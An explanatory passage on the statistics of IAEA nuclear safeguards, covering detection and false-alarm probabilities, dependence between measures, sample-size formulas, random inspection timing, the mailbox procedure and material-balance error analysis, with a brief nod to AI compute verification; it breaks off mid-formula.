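# How IAEA safeguards combine detection probabilities, and what AI compute verification could borrow

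## What IAEA safeguards try to detect and what independence means

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that States do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) recounts that, before the IAEA existed, some of the countries that first exported reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to see what the buyers did with them. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over this work and made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Its task grew after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon States: China,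 France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards.

Such a State signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It undertakes to keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, report its stocks to the IAEA, describe the design of its nuclear facilities and admit inspectors. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all the State's peaceful activities, including material that the State has failed to declare. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) sets three generic objectives for States with these agreements:

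- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites, for example when an operator hides uranium targets in a declared reactor to make plutonium;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the State as a whole.

The first objective suits calculation best, because inspectors can sample from the State's own list of the items that should be there, whereas they have no such list of secret sites. The IAEA worked mostly on the first objective until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led it to look much harder for undeclared work. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes this change as adding qualitative analysis of information to the older, mostly quantitative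 checks.

The same two authors, both safeguards specialists, write that every version of the system relies on the hypothesis that a State that breaks its agreement will leave indications, either physical or in information, which inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors find none, the IAEA may conclude that the State has complied. Finding nothing is weak evidence of compliance if inspectors would probably have missed a violation, so the conclusion depends on their chance of detecting one.

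### The measures

INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model text for comprehensive agreements, gives material accountancy "fundamental importance" and makes containment and surveillance (C/S) "important complementary measures". Accountancy resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator keeps books, periodically measures what is physically present and reports the difference, and inspectors check the books and measure some of the material themselves. C/S consists of walls, containers, seals, cameras and monitors that show whether anyone touched or moved material between inspections. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again.

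Inspectors visit the site, sometimes on a randomly chosen date and sometimes with little or no notice. They also compare buildings with their declared design. The US Department of Energy (2021) also lists environmental sampling as a safeguards measure. An inspector wipes a surface with clean cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles that reveal what kind of nuclear work has gone on nearby. Analysts at headquarters compare the State's reports with satellite images and other information.

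### How much material, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection", but it gives no numerical values for these terms. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, identified four quantities that needed values: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. In 1977 the panel proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough (1978), in *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA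 Safeguards*, reported that the Agency was still developing technical criteria to clarify the objective.

*IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983) explained that nobody can deduce these goals from physics and that policy played a part in choosing them. The target at a given plant could be stricter or looser than the general goal. At a typical research reactor, inspectors counting fuel aimed to notice a single missing assembly, which holds at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. At large plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, measurement uncertainty was about 1% of the material, which can be more than a bomb's worth. In a few plants handling low enriched uranium, the IAEA had to settle for a target of up to five significant quantities.

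A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction. Conversion time is the time a State would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates suppose a well-prepared State, with the necessary plants already built, the processes tested and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon finished. They leave out transport and final assembly. The current values are these:

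| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in unirradiated compounds or mixtures; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | as for plutonium |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | as for plutonium |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
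| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the SQs for plutonium and high enriched uranium are about eight times too large. The factor of eight fits the most demanding case in his group's estimates, in which a technically advanced State makes a one-kiloton weapon from 1 kg of plutonium. For a 20-kiloton weapon and a State of low technical capability, the estimate is 6 kg, much closer to the IAEA's 8 kg. He objects less to the shortest conversion time. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and he is puzzled that the IAEA's goal for detecting the loss of such material was a month.

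The dispute matters for every later calculation because a detection probability is always defined for a specific amount of material. An inspection plan with a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium will generally have a smaller chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg.

### Misses and false alarms

Statisticians treat an inspection as a test of the hypothesis that nothing is missing. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that the test signals a violation when there is none. The non-detection probability, β, is the chance that it gives no signal when there is a violation, so the detection probability is 1 − β. For a given set of measurements, if inspectors require a larger discrepancy before they raise an alarm, α falls and β rises.

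In 1983 the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability (α) under 5%. It used the 5% figure only to calculate sample sizes. The actual rate of false accusations was far lower, because inspectors follow up each anomaly and look for an innocent cause. They can't follow up a missed diversion in the same way, because no anomaly alerts them to it. Follow-up also raises the probability of missing a diversion (β), because a State that has diverted material gets a chance to explain the anomaly away.

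Detection depends on two probabilities. Selection probability is the chance that inspectors pick at least one falsified item, or that they are looking while evidence of a violation still exists. Identification probability is the chance that a measurement or check identifies the falsified item or event once selected. Suppose an operator has emptied one container out of many, the sample has a 90% chance of including it, and the instrument identifies an emptied container 70% of the time when inspectors measure one. The detection probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This multiplication doesn't assume independence, because the 70% applies only to containers that inspectors have selected.

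When IAEA planners sample items at random, they commonly choose a desired detection probability of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.9 (high) and use a formula to calculate how many items to check. The formula assumes that measurements have no error, so the achieved probability can be lower than the desired one, as the glossary warns. In the example above, a plan at the high level achieves 63%, and one at the low level achieves 14%. The gap is large enough to have prompted *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, a paper by researchers at the IAEA, two US national laboratories and an American university. The study estimates the achieved probability for each stratum, a group of similar items that inspectors sample together.

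A shortfall can also occur simply because inspectors do not carry out the full plan. In 1981 the IAEA performed only about 54% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with States, and in 1979 only 39%. It cut back mainly at the less sensitive plants and still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive ones.

All these figures describe accountancy. In the 1983 booklet, the IAEA acknowledged that it had no satisfactory way to quantify what cameras and seals add, so it could not calculate the overall detection probability at a plant that uses both, as plants normally do. That calculation requires knowing how likely the measures are to fail together.

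### Independence

Two measures are independent if one missing a violation does not change the chance that the other misses it. IAEA documents often use the word in another sense, for measurements that inspectors make themselves instead of relying on what the operator reports. Two measurements can both be independent of the operator and still tend to miss the same violations.

Take two measures, each of which misses 10% of violations. The chance that both miss is the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses *given that the first has missed*:

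P(both miss) = β₁ × P(second misses | first misses)

If the measures are independent, the last term is 10%, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of violations. If they always fail together, the last term is 100% and they miss 10%, so the second measure adds nothing. If each measure catches everything the other misses, the joint miss rate is zero. The two miss rates alone therefore show only that the joint rate is between 0 and 10%. For any two measures, the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of β₁ and β₂, and at least the larger of zero and β₁ + β₂ − 1.

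Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two kinds of miss raises the joint miss rate in the example to 1.9%, nearly double the rate if they were independent. The gap between independent and dependent measures widens as more are added. Three independent measures with 10% miss rates would together miss one violation in a thousand, while three that always fail together would still miss one in ten.

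The same arithmetic applies inside a single measure. Suppose the sample contains two emptied containers and the instrument detects each 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it misses both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But measurement error has a systematic part as well as a random part, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error. If the calibration fault accounts for all the errors, the probability of missing both rises to 0.3.

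In safeguards, an opponent can also look for a single deception that defeats several measures. For example, a State that has diverted fuel assemblies from one site can borrow genuine assemblies from another during an inspection. The inspectors then count the right number of assemblies and confirm by measuring radiation that the fuel is real. Both checks miss the diversion for the same reason, which is called a common failure mode, so a third check on the same assemblies would hardly help. Inspecting both sites at the same time does help, because the borrowed assemblies cannot be at both.

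An inspectorate can handle dependence in four ways. It can assume independence and multiply the miss rates, which is easy but may be badly wrong. It can design for independence, for example by choosing items and dates at random so that the State cannot plan its concealment around them, or by covering the same route with two devices that share no failure mode (dual C/S). It can estimate how strongly the errors are correlated and include that in the calculation. Or it can avoid relying on independence by reporting a separate figure for each measure, or by using the upper limit on the chance that both miss. In the example that limit is 10%, which holds whatever the dependence but ignores any detection the second measure adds.

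## Random sampling of items and inspection dates

A large fuel plant may hold tens of thousands of containers, and inspectors have a few days to check them. They measure a random selection and draw a conclusion about the rest. They also visit on randomly chosen days of the year. Because both choices are random, the inspectors can calculate the State's chance of escaping detection.

### Attributes and variables

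In attributes sampling, inspectors classify each item as acceptable or defective. In variables sampling, they record an amount for each item, combine the amounts into a total, and compare it with the operator's. In a manual of statistics for inspectors, the IAEA (1982) explained that the difference lies in how they use the measurement, not in its quality. Tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should is an attributes test. So is a careful weighing followed by chemical analysis, if inspectors use the result only to decide whether the container passes. If they also add up the small differences between their results and the operator's, they are doing variables sampling, which the next section covers with the statistical tests of the material balance.

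Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, assume that a defect is obvious to anyone who looks, so they set the false alarm probability at zero. This is reasonable for counting fuel assemblies but only approximate for instrument measurements. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, reproduce the formulas that IAEA planners use, in which an item counts as defective if its measured value is more than three standard deviations of measurement error below its declared value. If errors are normally distributed, a correctly declared item fails this test about once in 740 measurements, so a batch of 44 such items produces at least one false alarm about 6% of the time.

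In the IAEA's attributes plans, a single defective item in the sample counts as detection. This rule minimizes the number of measurements but doesn't specify what inspectors do after finding a defect. The 1982 manual mentions checking every item in the stratum, which is rarely possible, or letting the operator correct the records before another inspection. According to the manual, inspectors will most likely estimate how much the defect changes the material balance.

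### The sample-size formula

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and a State wants to remove 8 kg, one significant quantity. It does best to falsify as few cans as it can, so it empties each one completely and needs four. In general, if the goal amount is M and each item holds x, the State must empty D = M/x items, rounded up to a whole number. (This D is a count of items and has nothing to do with the D statistic.)

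The inspectors draw n cans from the N in the store and do not put any back. Take the four emptied cans in turn. The first one escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it has escaped, N − 1 cans remain to be considered, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way gives the exact chance that the sample contains no emptied can:

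P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. It is awkward to solve for n, but each fraction is a little smaller than the one before it. Replacing all of them with the first therefore gives an upper limit on the miss probability:

P(miss) ≤ (1 − n/N)^D

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted miss probability β, and solving for n, gives the IAEA's formula:

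n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

For the plutonium store, β = 0.1 and the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so n = 100 × (1 − 0.562), which rounds to 44 cans. The exact miss probability is (56 × 55 × 54 × 53)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or 9.4%.

With 43 cans the exact figure would be just over 10%, so in this case the approximation adds no samples. Krieger and Burr, who worked at the IAEA, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact calculation needs at most three fewer samples in every case relevant to safeguards. That difference can still matter when each sample requires a laboratory analysis, or when the stock is tiny. If a store holds five of these cans and the State empties four, any two cans must include an emptied one, but the formula gives a sample size of three. Lee and colleagues, who work at a South Korean safeguards institute, attribute the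 approximation to the early 1990s, when inspectors worked out sample sizes on hand-held calculators. They recommend the exact calculation for their country's own inspections.

The required sample grows in proportion to the stock. A store of 1,000 such cans would need 438 samples for the same assurance, because the State still has to empty only four. An opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one because it estimates a proportion. The inspector is looking for a fixed number of bad items, which make up a smaller share of the stock as it grows. The sample size also depends heavily on the level of assurance. At the IAEA's low level (20%), the store of 100 cans needs 6 samples, and at the medium level (50%) it needs 16.

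The formula assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same mass. If two of the 100 cans held 4 kg each, the State could get its 8 kg by emptying just those two, and a sample of 44 would miss both with probability 31%. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines the effects of this assumption.

### Diversion spread over several strata

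Plants keep nuclear material in many forms, so inspectors group similar items into strata and sample each stratum separately. They plan each sample as if the State would take the whole goal amount from that stratum. A State could instead take a little from each stratum, so that no single sample gives inspectors a good chance of detecting the loss.

The formula turns out to cover this strategy. Let the State take a share s of the goal amount from one stratum. It then empties sD items there instead of D. The inspectors chose n so that 1 − n/N is no more than β^(1/D), so the chance of missing all of the emptied items is at most β^(1/D) raised to the power sD, which is β^s. If the State takes shares s₁, s₂ and so on from different strata, the chance that every sample misses is at most

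β^s₁ × β^s₂ × … = β^(s₁ + s₂ + …) = β

because the shares add up to one. Inspectors who protect each stratum against the loss of the full amount have therefore also protected the plant against every way of dividing it.

Add to the store a second stratum of 200 smaller cans, each holding 1 kg. The State would have to empty eight of these to obtain 8 kg, and the formula gives a sample of 51. The exact miss probabilities for several ways of taking 8 kg are:

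| Taken from the 2 kg cans | Taken from the 1 kg cans | Miss among the 2 kg cans | Miss among the 1 kg cans | Both samples miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | none | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4% |
| 6 kg | 2 kg | 17.1% | 55.4% | 9.5% |
| 4 kg | 4 kg | 31.1% | 30.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 kg | 6 kg | 56.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| none | 8 kg | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The IAEA's 1982 manual gives a larger example, a low enriched uranium fuel plant with about 67,700 items in seven strata, a goal amount of 1,500 kg of uranium and β = 0.05. The seven samples total 994 items, or 1.5% of all items. In one diversion it considers, the State takes 400 kg from the first stratum, 1,000 kg from the second and 100 kg from the sixth. Individually, the samples from these strata miss the losses with probabilities of 45%, 14% and 81%, but the probability that all three miss is 4.9%.

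These probabilities can be multiplied because inspectors draw a fresh set of random numbers for each stratum. The State may plan its removals from large and small cans together, but once it has made them, the draw among the large cans does not affect the draw among the small ones. Inspectors therefore do not have to guess the State's intentions or assume that they are random. If inspectors instead took every fifth can in each stratum, starting with the third, a State that worked out the rule would empty only the cans in between, and both samples would miss the removals for the same reason.

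The weakest stratum limits the overall protection. In the manual's illustration, a State obtains 60% of the goal amount by falsifying items. If every stratum has β = 0.05, the State escapes detection with probability 0.05^0.6, or 17%. If inspectors can achieve only β = 0.5 in one stratum, the State takes the full 60% from that stratum and escapes with probability 0.5^0.6, or 66%, however thoroughly they check the others.

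This is also why the IAEA does not save money by taking fewer samples where measurements are expensive. Its manual checks the formula against a game in which the State picks the items that give it the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspectors pick the sample sizes that minimize that chance. Once the planners have fixed the goal amount and β, the game's solution does not depend on the cost of measuring in each stratum. For the two largest strata in the uranium plant, the game gives 479 and 477 samples, and the formula gives 470 and 475. The results are this close because no container in that plant holds more than 20 kg, while the State needs 1,500 kg.

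### Emptied, half-emptied and slightly short

The examples so far assume that the State empties every can it takes plutonium from, but it could also take a little from many cans. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes three levels of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. A State could obtain 8 kg from the store of 2 kg cans by emptying four cans (gross defects), taking half of the plutonium from eight (partial defects), or taking 4% from all 100 (bias defects).

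If the State spreads the loss over more items, inspectors are more likely to pick a falsified one, but a crude instrument is less likely to recognise it. Inspectors therefore need a quick, crude check on many items, to catch the few that are empty, and a slow, precise measurement on only a few, because small losses must be spread over many items to add up to the same total.

The 1982 manual turns this into a rule. Let γ be the largest missing fraction that an instrument may overlook. The State's best reply is to take just under that fraction from each can, so that it has to falsify M/(γx) cans. The sample for the next, more precise instrument is therefore

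n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

For a check by tipping, the manual suggests that γ might be one half. For an instrument, it suggests four times the relative standard deviation, so an instrument with a relative standard deviation of 5% has a γ of 20%. The manual's method is designed to assume that inspectors never recognise a shortfall smaller than γ. They often would, so the method requires more samples than necessary. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) showed that a better approximation requires fewer samples, while the chance of detection still depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the State divides it among the strata.

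For the store of 100 cans, suppose the inspectors have a crude check that detects the loss of half a can's contents, an instrument with a 5% standard deviation, and a laboratory. Under the rule, they need to check 44 cans by any method to catch four empty ones. Of these 44, at least 26 need the 5% instrument or better to catch eight cans that are just under half empty, and 11 of those 26 need laboratory analysis to catch 20 cans that are just under 20% short. Better measurements also detect larger losses, so the inspectors can send 11 cans to the laboratory, use the 5% instrument on 15 and use the crude check on 18. The IAEA calls this a nested sampling plan, and it keeps the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* showed that inspectors can combine any number of measurement methods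 in this way and still guarantee a chosen detection probability. Inspectors test the totals to find shortfalls too small for the laboratory to detect in a single can.

Lee and colleagues describe how the IAEA adjusts figures like these in practice. Planners first decide which defects are plausible. For cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, they plan for gross and partial defects, and for uranium dioxide powder they plan for all three types. They calculate an initial sample for each method as if the methods worked independently. Then they multiply the methods' miss probabilities together to find the State's best option. The options range from emptying the smallest number of items to taking so little from each item that the most precise method would recognise the defect only 16% of the time. If the highest combined miss probability exceeds the permitted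 β, planners add samples for the most precise method and remove some from the next most precise. If it is below β, they can sometimes shift samples the other way and save effort.

The product accounts for one kind of dependence by leaving out the falsified items that the earlier methods have already sampled. But it assumes that every falsified item is short by the same amount, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. A State could instead empty one can and take a little from each of twenty others. The 1982 manual shows that the product rule also covers such mixtures, with β raised to the total share as before, provided that an instrument always detects defects above its threshold and never those below. Real instruments become less reliable gradually as defects get smaller, so for them the proof is only a good guide.

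### A fault shared by every measurement

The IAEA's adjusted formula accounts for imperfect instruments by treating m falsified items, each of which the instrument recognises with probability q, as m × q items that it would recognise with certainty. This is reasonable if the instrument's failures on different items are independent, but choosing items at random does not make them independent.

In the earlier example, inspectors sample 44 of 100 cans, four of which have been emptied. Suppose the identification probability is 0.8. The exact probabilities that the sample contains none, one, two, three or four emptied cans are 9.4%, 31.1%, 37.2%, 18.9% and 3.5%. If it contains k emptied cans and the instrument's errors are independent, the instrument misses them all with probability 0.2^k. Weighting 0.2^k by the sampling probabilities gives a total miss probability of 17.2%, so the inspectors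 detect the diversion with probability 82.8%. This is higher than 0.8 times the 90.6% chance that the sample contains at least one emptied can, because a sample with two or more gives the inspectors more than one chance to identify one.

Now suppose that the 20% failure rate has a single cause, such as a wrong calibration that blinds the instrument to every emptied can on that visit. Extra emptied cans in the sample no longer help, and the detection probability is exactly 0.8 × 90.6%, or 72.5%. In an intermediate case, the shared fault occurs 10% of the time and separate errors make up the rest of the 20%. Measuring every can in the store makes the differences much clearer:

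| Source of the instrument's 20% failure rate | Detection with 44 cans | Detection with all 100 cans |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors on each can | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| Half shared fault, half separate errors | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| One shared fault | 72.5% | 80.0% |

More sampling brings inspectors close to certain detection if the errors are independent, but it cannot raise the detection probability above 80% if they share one cause. The manual describes the same kind of limit for measured amounts, where taking more samples reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

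A State can create a shared fault on purpose by replacing diverted material with dummy items, which the glossary lists as a concealment method. A filling that passes the measurement in one can will probably pass in all of them, so errors are least likely to be independent when a State is diverting material, which is the case safeguards exist to detect. Inspectors can estimate a calibration error by measuring standards of known content. To detect a good dummy, they need a second measurement that relies on a different physical property, and it helps only to the extent that the same dummy does not pass both. Inspectors cannot determine from the calculation alone which row of the table applies. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* approaches this question by simulating inspections with realistic measurement errors.

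Inspectors can sample only from the operator's list, so an item missing from it cannot be selected. The operator must also commit to the declared contents before learning which items the inspectors have picked. Otherwise, it could falsify all the records and then correct only those of the selected items.

### Random dates

Some violations leave evidence for only a limited time. An operator might use a declared plant for an undeclared purpose and then restore it. In its glossary, the IAEA calls the period during which inspectors could detect such an event its persistence time, and it bases the selection probability on this time and on the frequency of inspections. It gives no formula, but a simple one follows from the same reasoning as before. If inspectors draw k dates independently and each day of the year is equally likely, one date misses evidence that lasts t days with probability 1 −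 t/365. The chance that at least one inspection falls within the period is

P(selection) = 1 − (1 − t/365)^k

Four randomly timed inspections a year have a 29% chance of finding evidence that lasts 30 days and a 68% chance of finding evidence that lasts 90 days. Reaching 90% would take 27 inspections a year for the 30-day evidence and 9 for the 90-day evidence. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the violation if they visit while the evidence exists. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, and misses on different visits are independent, four inspections have a 53% chance of detecting the 90-day violation. If a single shared weakness causes all the misses, the chance is 47%.

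If a State knows that inspections fall on fixed dates about 91 days apart, an operator can start work the morning after the inspectors leave and remove the traces before they return. The inspectors will never find evidence that lasts 90 days or less. But a fixed schedule is better for evidence that lasts longer than the interval between inspections. Inspectors are certain to find evidence that lasts 100 days if they visit on the fixed dates, but have a 72% probability of finding it if they visit on four random dates in the year.

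Random dates can also become predictable. A State that knows it will have four inspections a year can count them, and if the fourth takes place in September, it knows there won't be another until January. The 29% and 68% hold only if the State has to choose its moment without knowing how many inspections remain. The inspectorate could avoid this problem by deciding each morning, with a probability of 4 in 365, whether to inspect that day. The selection probabilities then fall slightly, to 28% and 63%, but they stay the same whatever the State has observed so far. The drawback is an uneven workload, since some years would bring one visit and others seven.

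Specialists have disagreed about what random timing gains, because they made different assumptions about whether the State fixes its diversion date in advance. *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, by Sanborn and Lu, describes a model by Canty and Avenhaus in which an inspector visits a reactor's spent fuel pool at the start of 4 months out of 12. Missing fuel stays missing, so the next visit will very probably reveal it, and the schedules differ only in how soon that happens. Canty and Avenhaus found that choosing the months at random led to earlier detection on average than regular visits. Their model required the State to fix its diversion date before the year began. Sanborn dropped this requirement and found that, over a wide class of strategies, the inspector could not achieve a shorter average delay than with regular visits. If a State diverts fuel just after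 an inspection, the expected time until the next one is the average interval, whether or not the intervals vary.

Sanborn's assumption is the more prudent one, because a State can watch inspectors come and go. Random timing therefore adds little when evidence is permanent and the average delay is what matters, but it helps much more when evidence disappears or inspectors cannot visit often enough to catch it on a schedule. At centrifuge enrichment plants, for example, operators could rearrange the machines to make highly enriched uranium and later put them back. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project negotiated an inspection approach for these plants in the early 1980s. It settled on unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls at random times, averaging between 4 and 12 a year depending on how long such a conversion would take. Twelve independent random visits in a year would have a 64% chance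 of finding evidence that lasts 30 days.

Random selection can also save effort. Each visit has fixed costs, such as travel and instrument calibration. Sanborn and Lu report a 1988 study by Markin, at Los Alamos, which found that choosing at random which plants or strata to verify can raise the chance of detection for a given budget, because inspectors avoid the fixed costs at those they skip. Spreading effort at random over all of them brings no such gain. The IAEA's consultants accepted the technical case in 1991 but worried about keeping plans confidential, inspector morale, and what to report for plants that were not selected.

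### Short notice and the mailbox

An inspection on a random date has no chance of detecting a violation if the operator can erase the evidence after receiving notice. Under the model agreement, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections involving plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice of others. The agreement therefore also allows the IAEA to carry out part of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) describes the IAEA's random inspections as random in both date and time, with short notice to the site. One purpose of these inspections is to give assurance that nobody is using a declared facility for undeclared work.

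At a fuel fabrication plant, inspectors face a further difficulty. Uranium arrives, becomes fuel and leaves, so much of it passes through between one annual stocktaking and the next. Inspectors could stay all year, or they could use a procedure that Gordon and Sanborn proposed in 1984 for enrichment plants. The operator sends the declared contents of each container to a "mailbox", a secure record that nobody can alter afterwards. The operator then keeps the container on site for an agreed residence time. Inspectors arrive at random and compare what they find with what the mailbox already holds. The operator has had to declare a value for every container without knowing which ones the inspectors would see, so their sample speaks for the whole flow. (A verifier who re-runs a random selection of declared AI workloads would depend on the same order of events.)

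Trials reviewed by Sanborn and Lu show what the procedure needs in practice. At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989–90, inspectors came at two hours' notice but had no working mailbox, and the IAEA did not meet its goal of verifying the whole flow. At a Westinghouse plant in 1993, the operator sent declarations by fax and entered them in a tamper-indicating computer on site. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, but a small percentage of items left the plant or entered the process before any inspector could have seen them. A State could deliberately exploit this gap, because such items have zero probability of being selected.

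In a 1995–96 trial at the ABB Atom plant in Sweden, inspectors reached the process area within 30 minutes and could check nearly all the material. The operator declared a week's work in advance. The trial grouped material by customer order, which solved the problem of short residence times but made it possible for the operator to substitute material from one order for another. The trial report was enthusiastic but acknowledged that the available resources did not give an adequate chance of finding defects. Inspectors need a large enough sample as well as fast access.

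If an operator holds each container for a week, eight random inspection dates in six months give a 27% chance that a particular container is there during at least one visit. A State that needs to take many containers over many weeks runs that risk repeatedly. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) proposed extending the method to detect undeclared production of low enriched uranium at centrifuge plants, because they judged that existing inspections did not detect it with adequate probability. The operator would report the plant's status to the mailbox every day.

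### Borrowed material

Short notice also makes it harder for a State to hide missing material by borrowing genuine material from another site. If a State replaces four missing cans in one store with four from a second store, and returns them before inspectors visit the second store, the inspectors will find nothing wrong even if they measure every can in both stores perfectly. The two inspections together have no chance of detecting this loss, even though each has a high detection probability when calculated separately.

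If inspectors are in both stores on the same day, the stores can be treated as two strata, and the result for divided diversions applies. If each sample has a 90% chance of finding a loss of 8 kg, the two together have at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, however the State divides the 8 kg between the stores. The glossary allows the inspections to take place at the same time or within a short period. They can cover facilities of one type, such as reactors that use the same fuel, or facilities linked by the flow of material, such as a fabrication plant and the reactors it supplies.

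Getting inspectors to many places at once is a practical burden, but a four-year trial in Canada, which the IAEA reported in 1987, suggests that it is more feasible than one critic, Petit, thought when he rejected the idea as impractical that year. The trial covered four plants that process uranium and a large number of reactors. Checking every transfer between them to guard against borrowing would have taken an estimated 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, while taking stock everywhere at the same time added 8 days a year. Where the dates did not quite match, inspectors covered the gap with temporary measures, including unannounced visits. A similar trial in South Korea in 1989, with one fabrication plant and eight reactors, roughly halved the inspection effort at the plant. The logistics were easier than the number of sites suggests, because only two of the reactors held fresh fuel.

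At fabrication plants, the IAEA may use short-notice random inspections instead of simultaneous ones. A State that cannot predict the inspection date must either keep borrowed material at the plant all the time, leaving it missing from where it belongs, or bring it in within hours. Both methods cover only the sites on the IAEA's list. If the State can borrow from an undeclared stock, inspectors could visit every declared store at the same time and find nothing missing.

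## Statistical tests of the material balance

Sampling finds cans that are empty or noticeably short. A State could instead take a little from every can, or draw off plutonium solution while it flows through a plant. No single item then looks wrong, so inspectors have to add up the measurements and test the total.

### The balance equation

At the end of each material balance period, often a year, the operator takes stock and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

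MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books. Suppose a plant started the year with 120 kg of plutonium, received 900 kg, shipped 910 kg and measured 106 kg at the end. It should have had 110 kg, so the MUF is 4 kg.

At a reactor or storage facility, where material stays in countable items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA regards any other value as a problem to investigate. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero, because every term in the balance contains measurement error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators mostly estimate it from models. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, σMUF, to judge whether it is larger than ordinary errors would produce.

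### How errors add up

Sandia, a US national laboratory, publishes software for these calculations. Its documentation, Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, uses a common model of measurement error:

measured value = true value × (1 + R + S)

The random error R changes with each measurement, while the systematic error S stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. For a plant that receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg, with relative standard deviations of 1% for R and 0.5% for S, the random error on one batch has a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. Over 400 batches these errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. The systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction, so it contributes 0.5% of 8,000 kg, or 40 kg. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 40²) = 40.2 kg.

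If the operator measured each batch four times, the random part would halve to 2 kg, but the total would still be 40 kg because repeating the measurement does not reduce systematic error. Systematic error is a form of dependence, like the shared fault in item sampling.

Operators can reduce systematic error by making it change more often. The IAEA's 1982 manual gives the example of six fuel pellets, with three sent to each of two laboratories. Each laboratory's error is the same for all three of its pellets but differs from the other laboratory's error. Statisticians call this a short-term systematic error. If the plant above recalibrated its instrument every month, and the twelve calibration errors were independent, the systematic contribution would fall from 40 kg to 40/√12, or about 11.5 kg. Any error from a faulty reference material used in every calibration would remain.

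A shared error can also cancel. If the opening and closing stocks are both 500 kg and the instrument reads 0.5% high on both occasions, both figures are 2.5 kg too high and their difference is correct. For stocks C₀ and C₁, measured at the same point without recalibration, Sandia's formula gives the variance of the difference as

(C₀² + C₁²)δR² + (C₁ − C₀)²δS²

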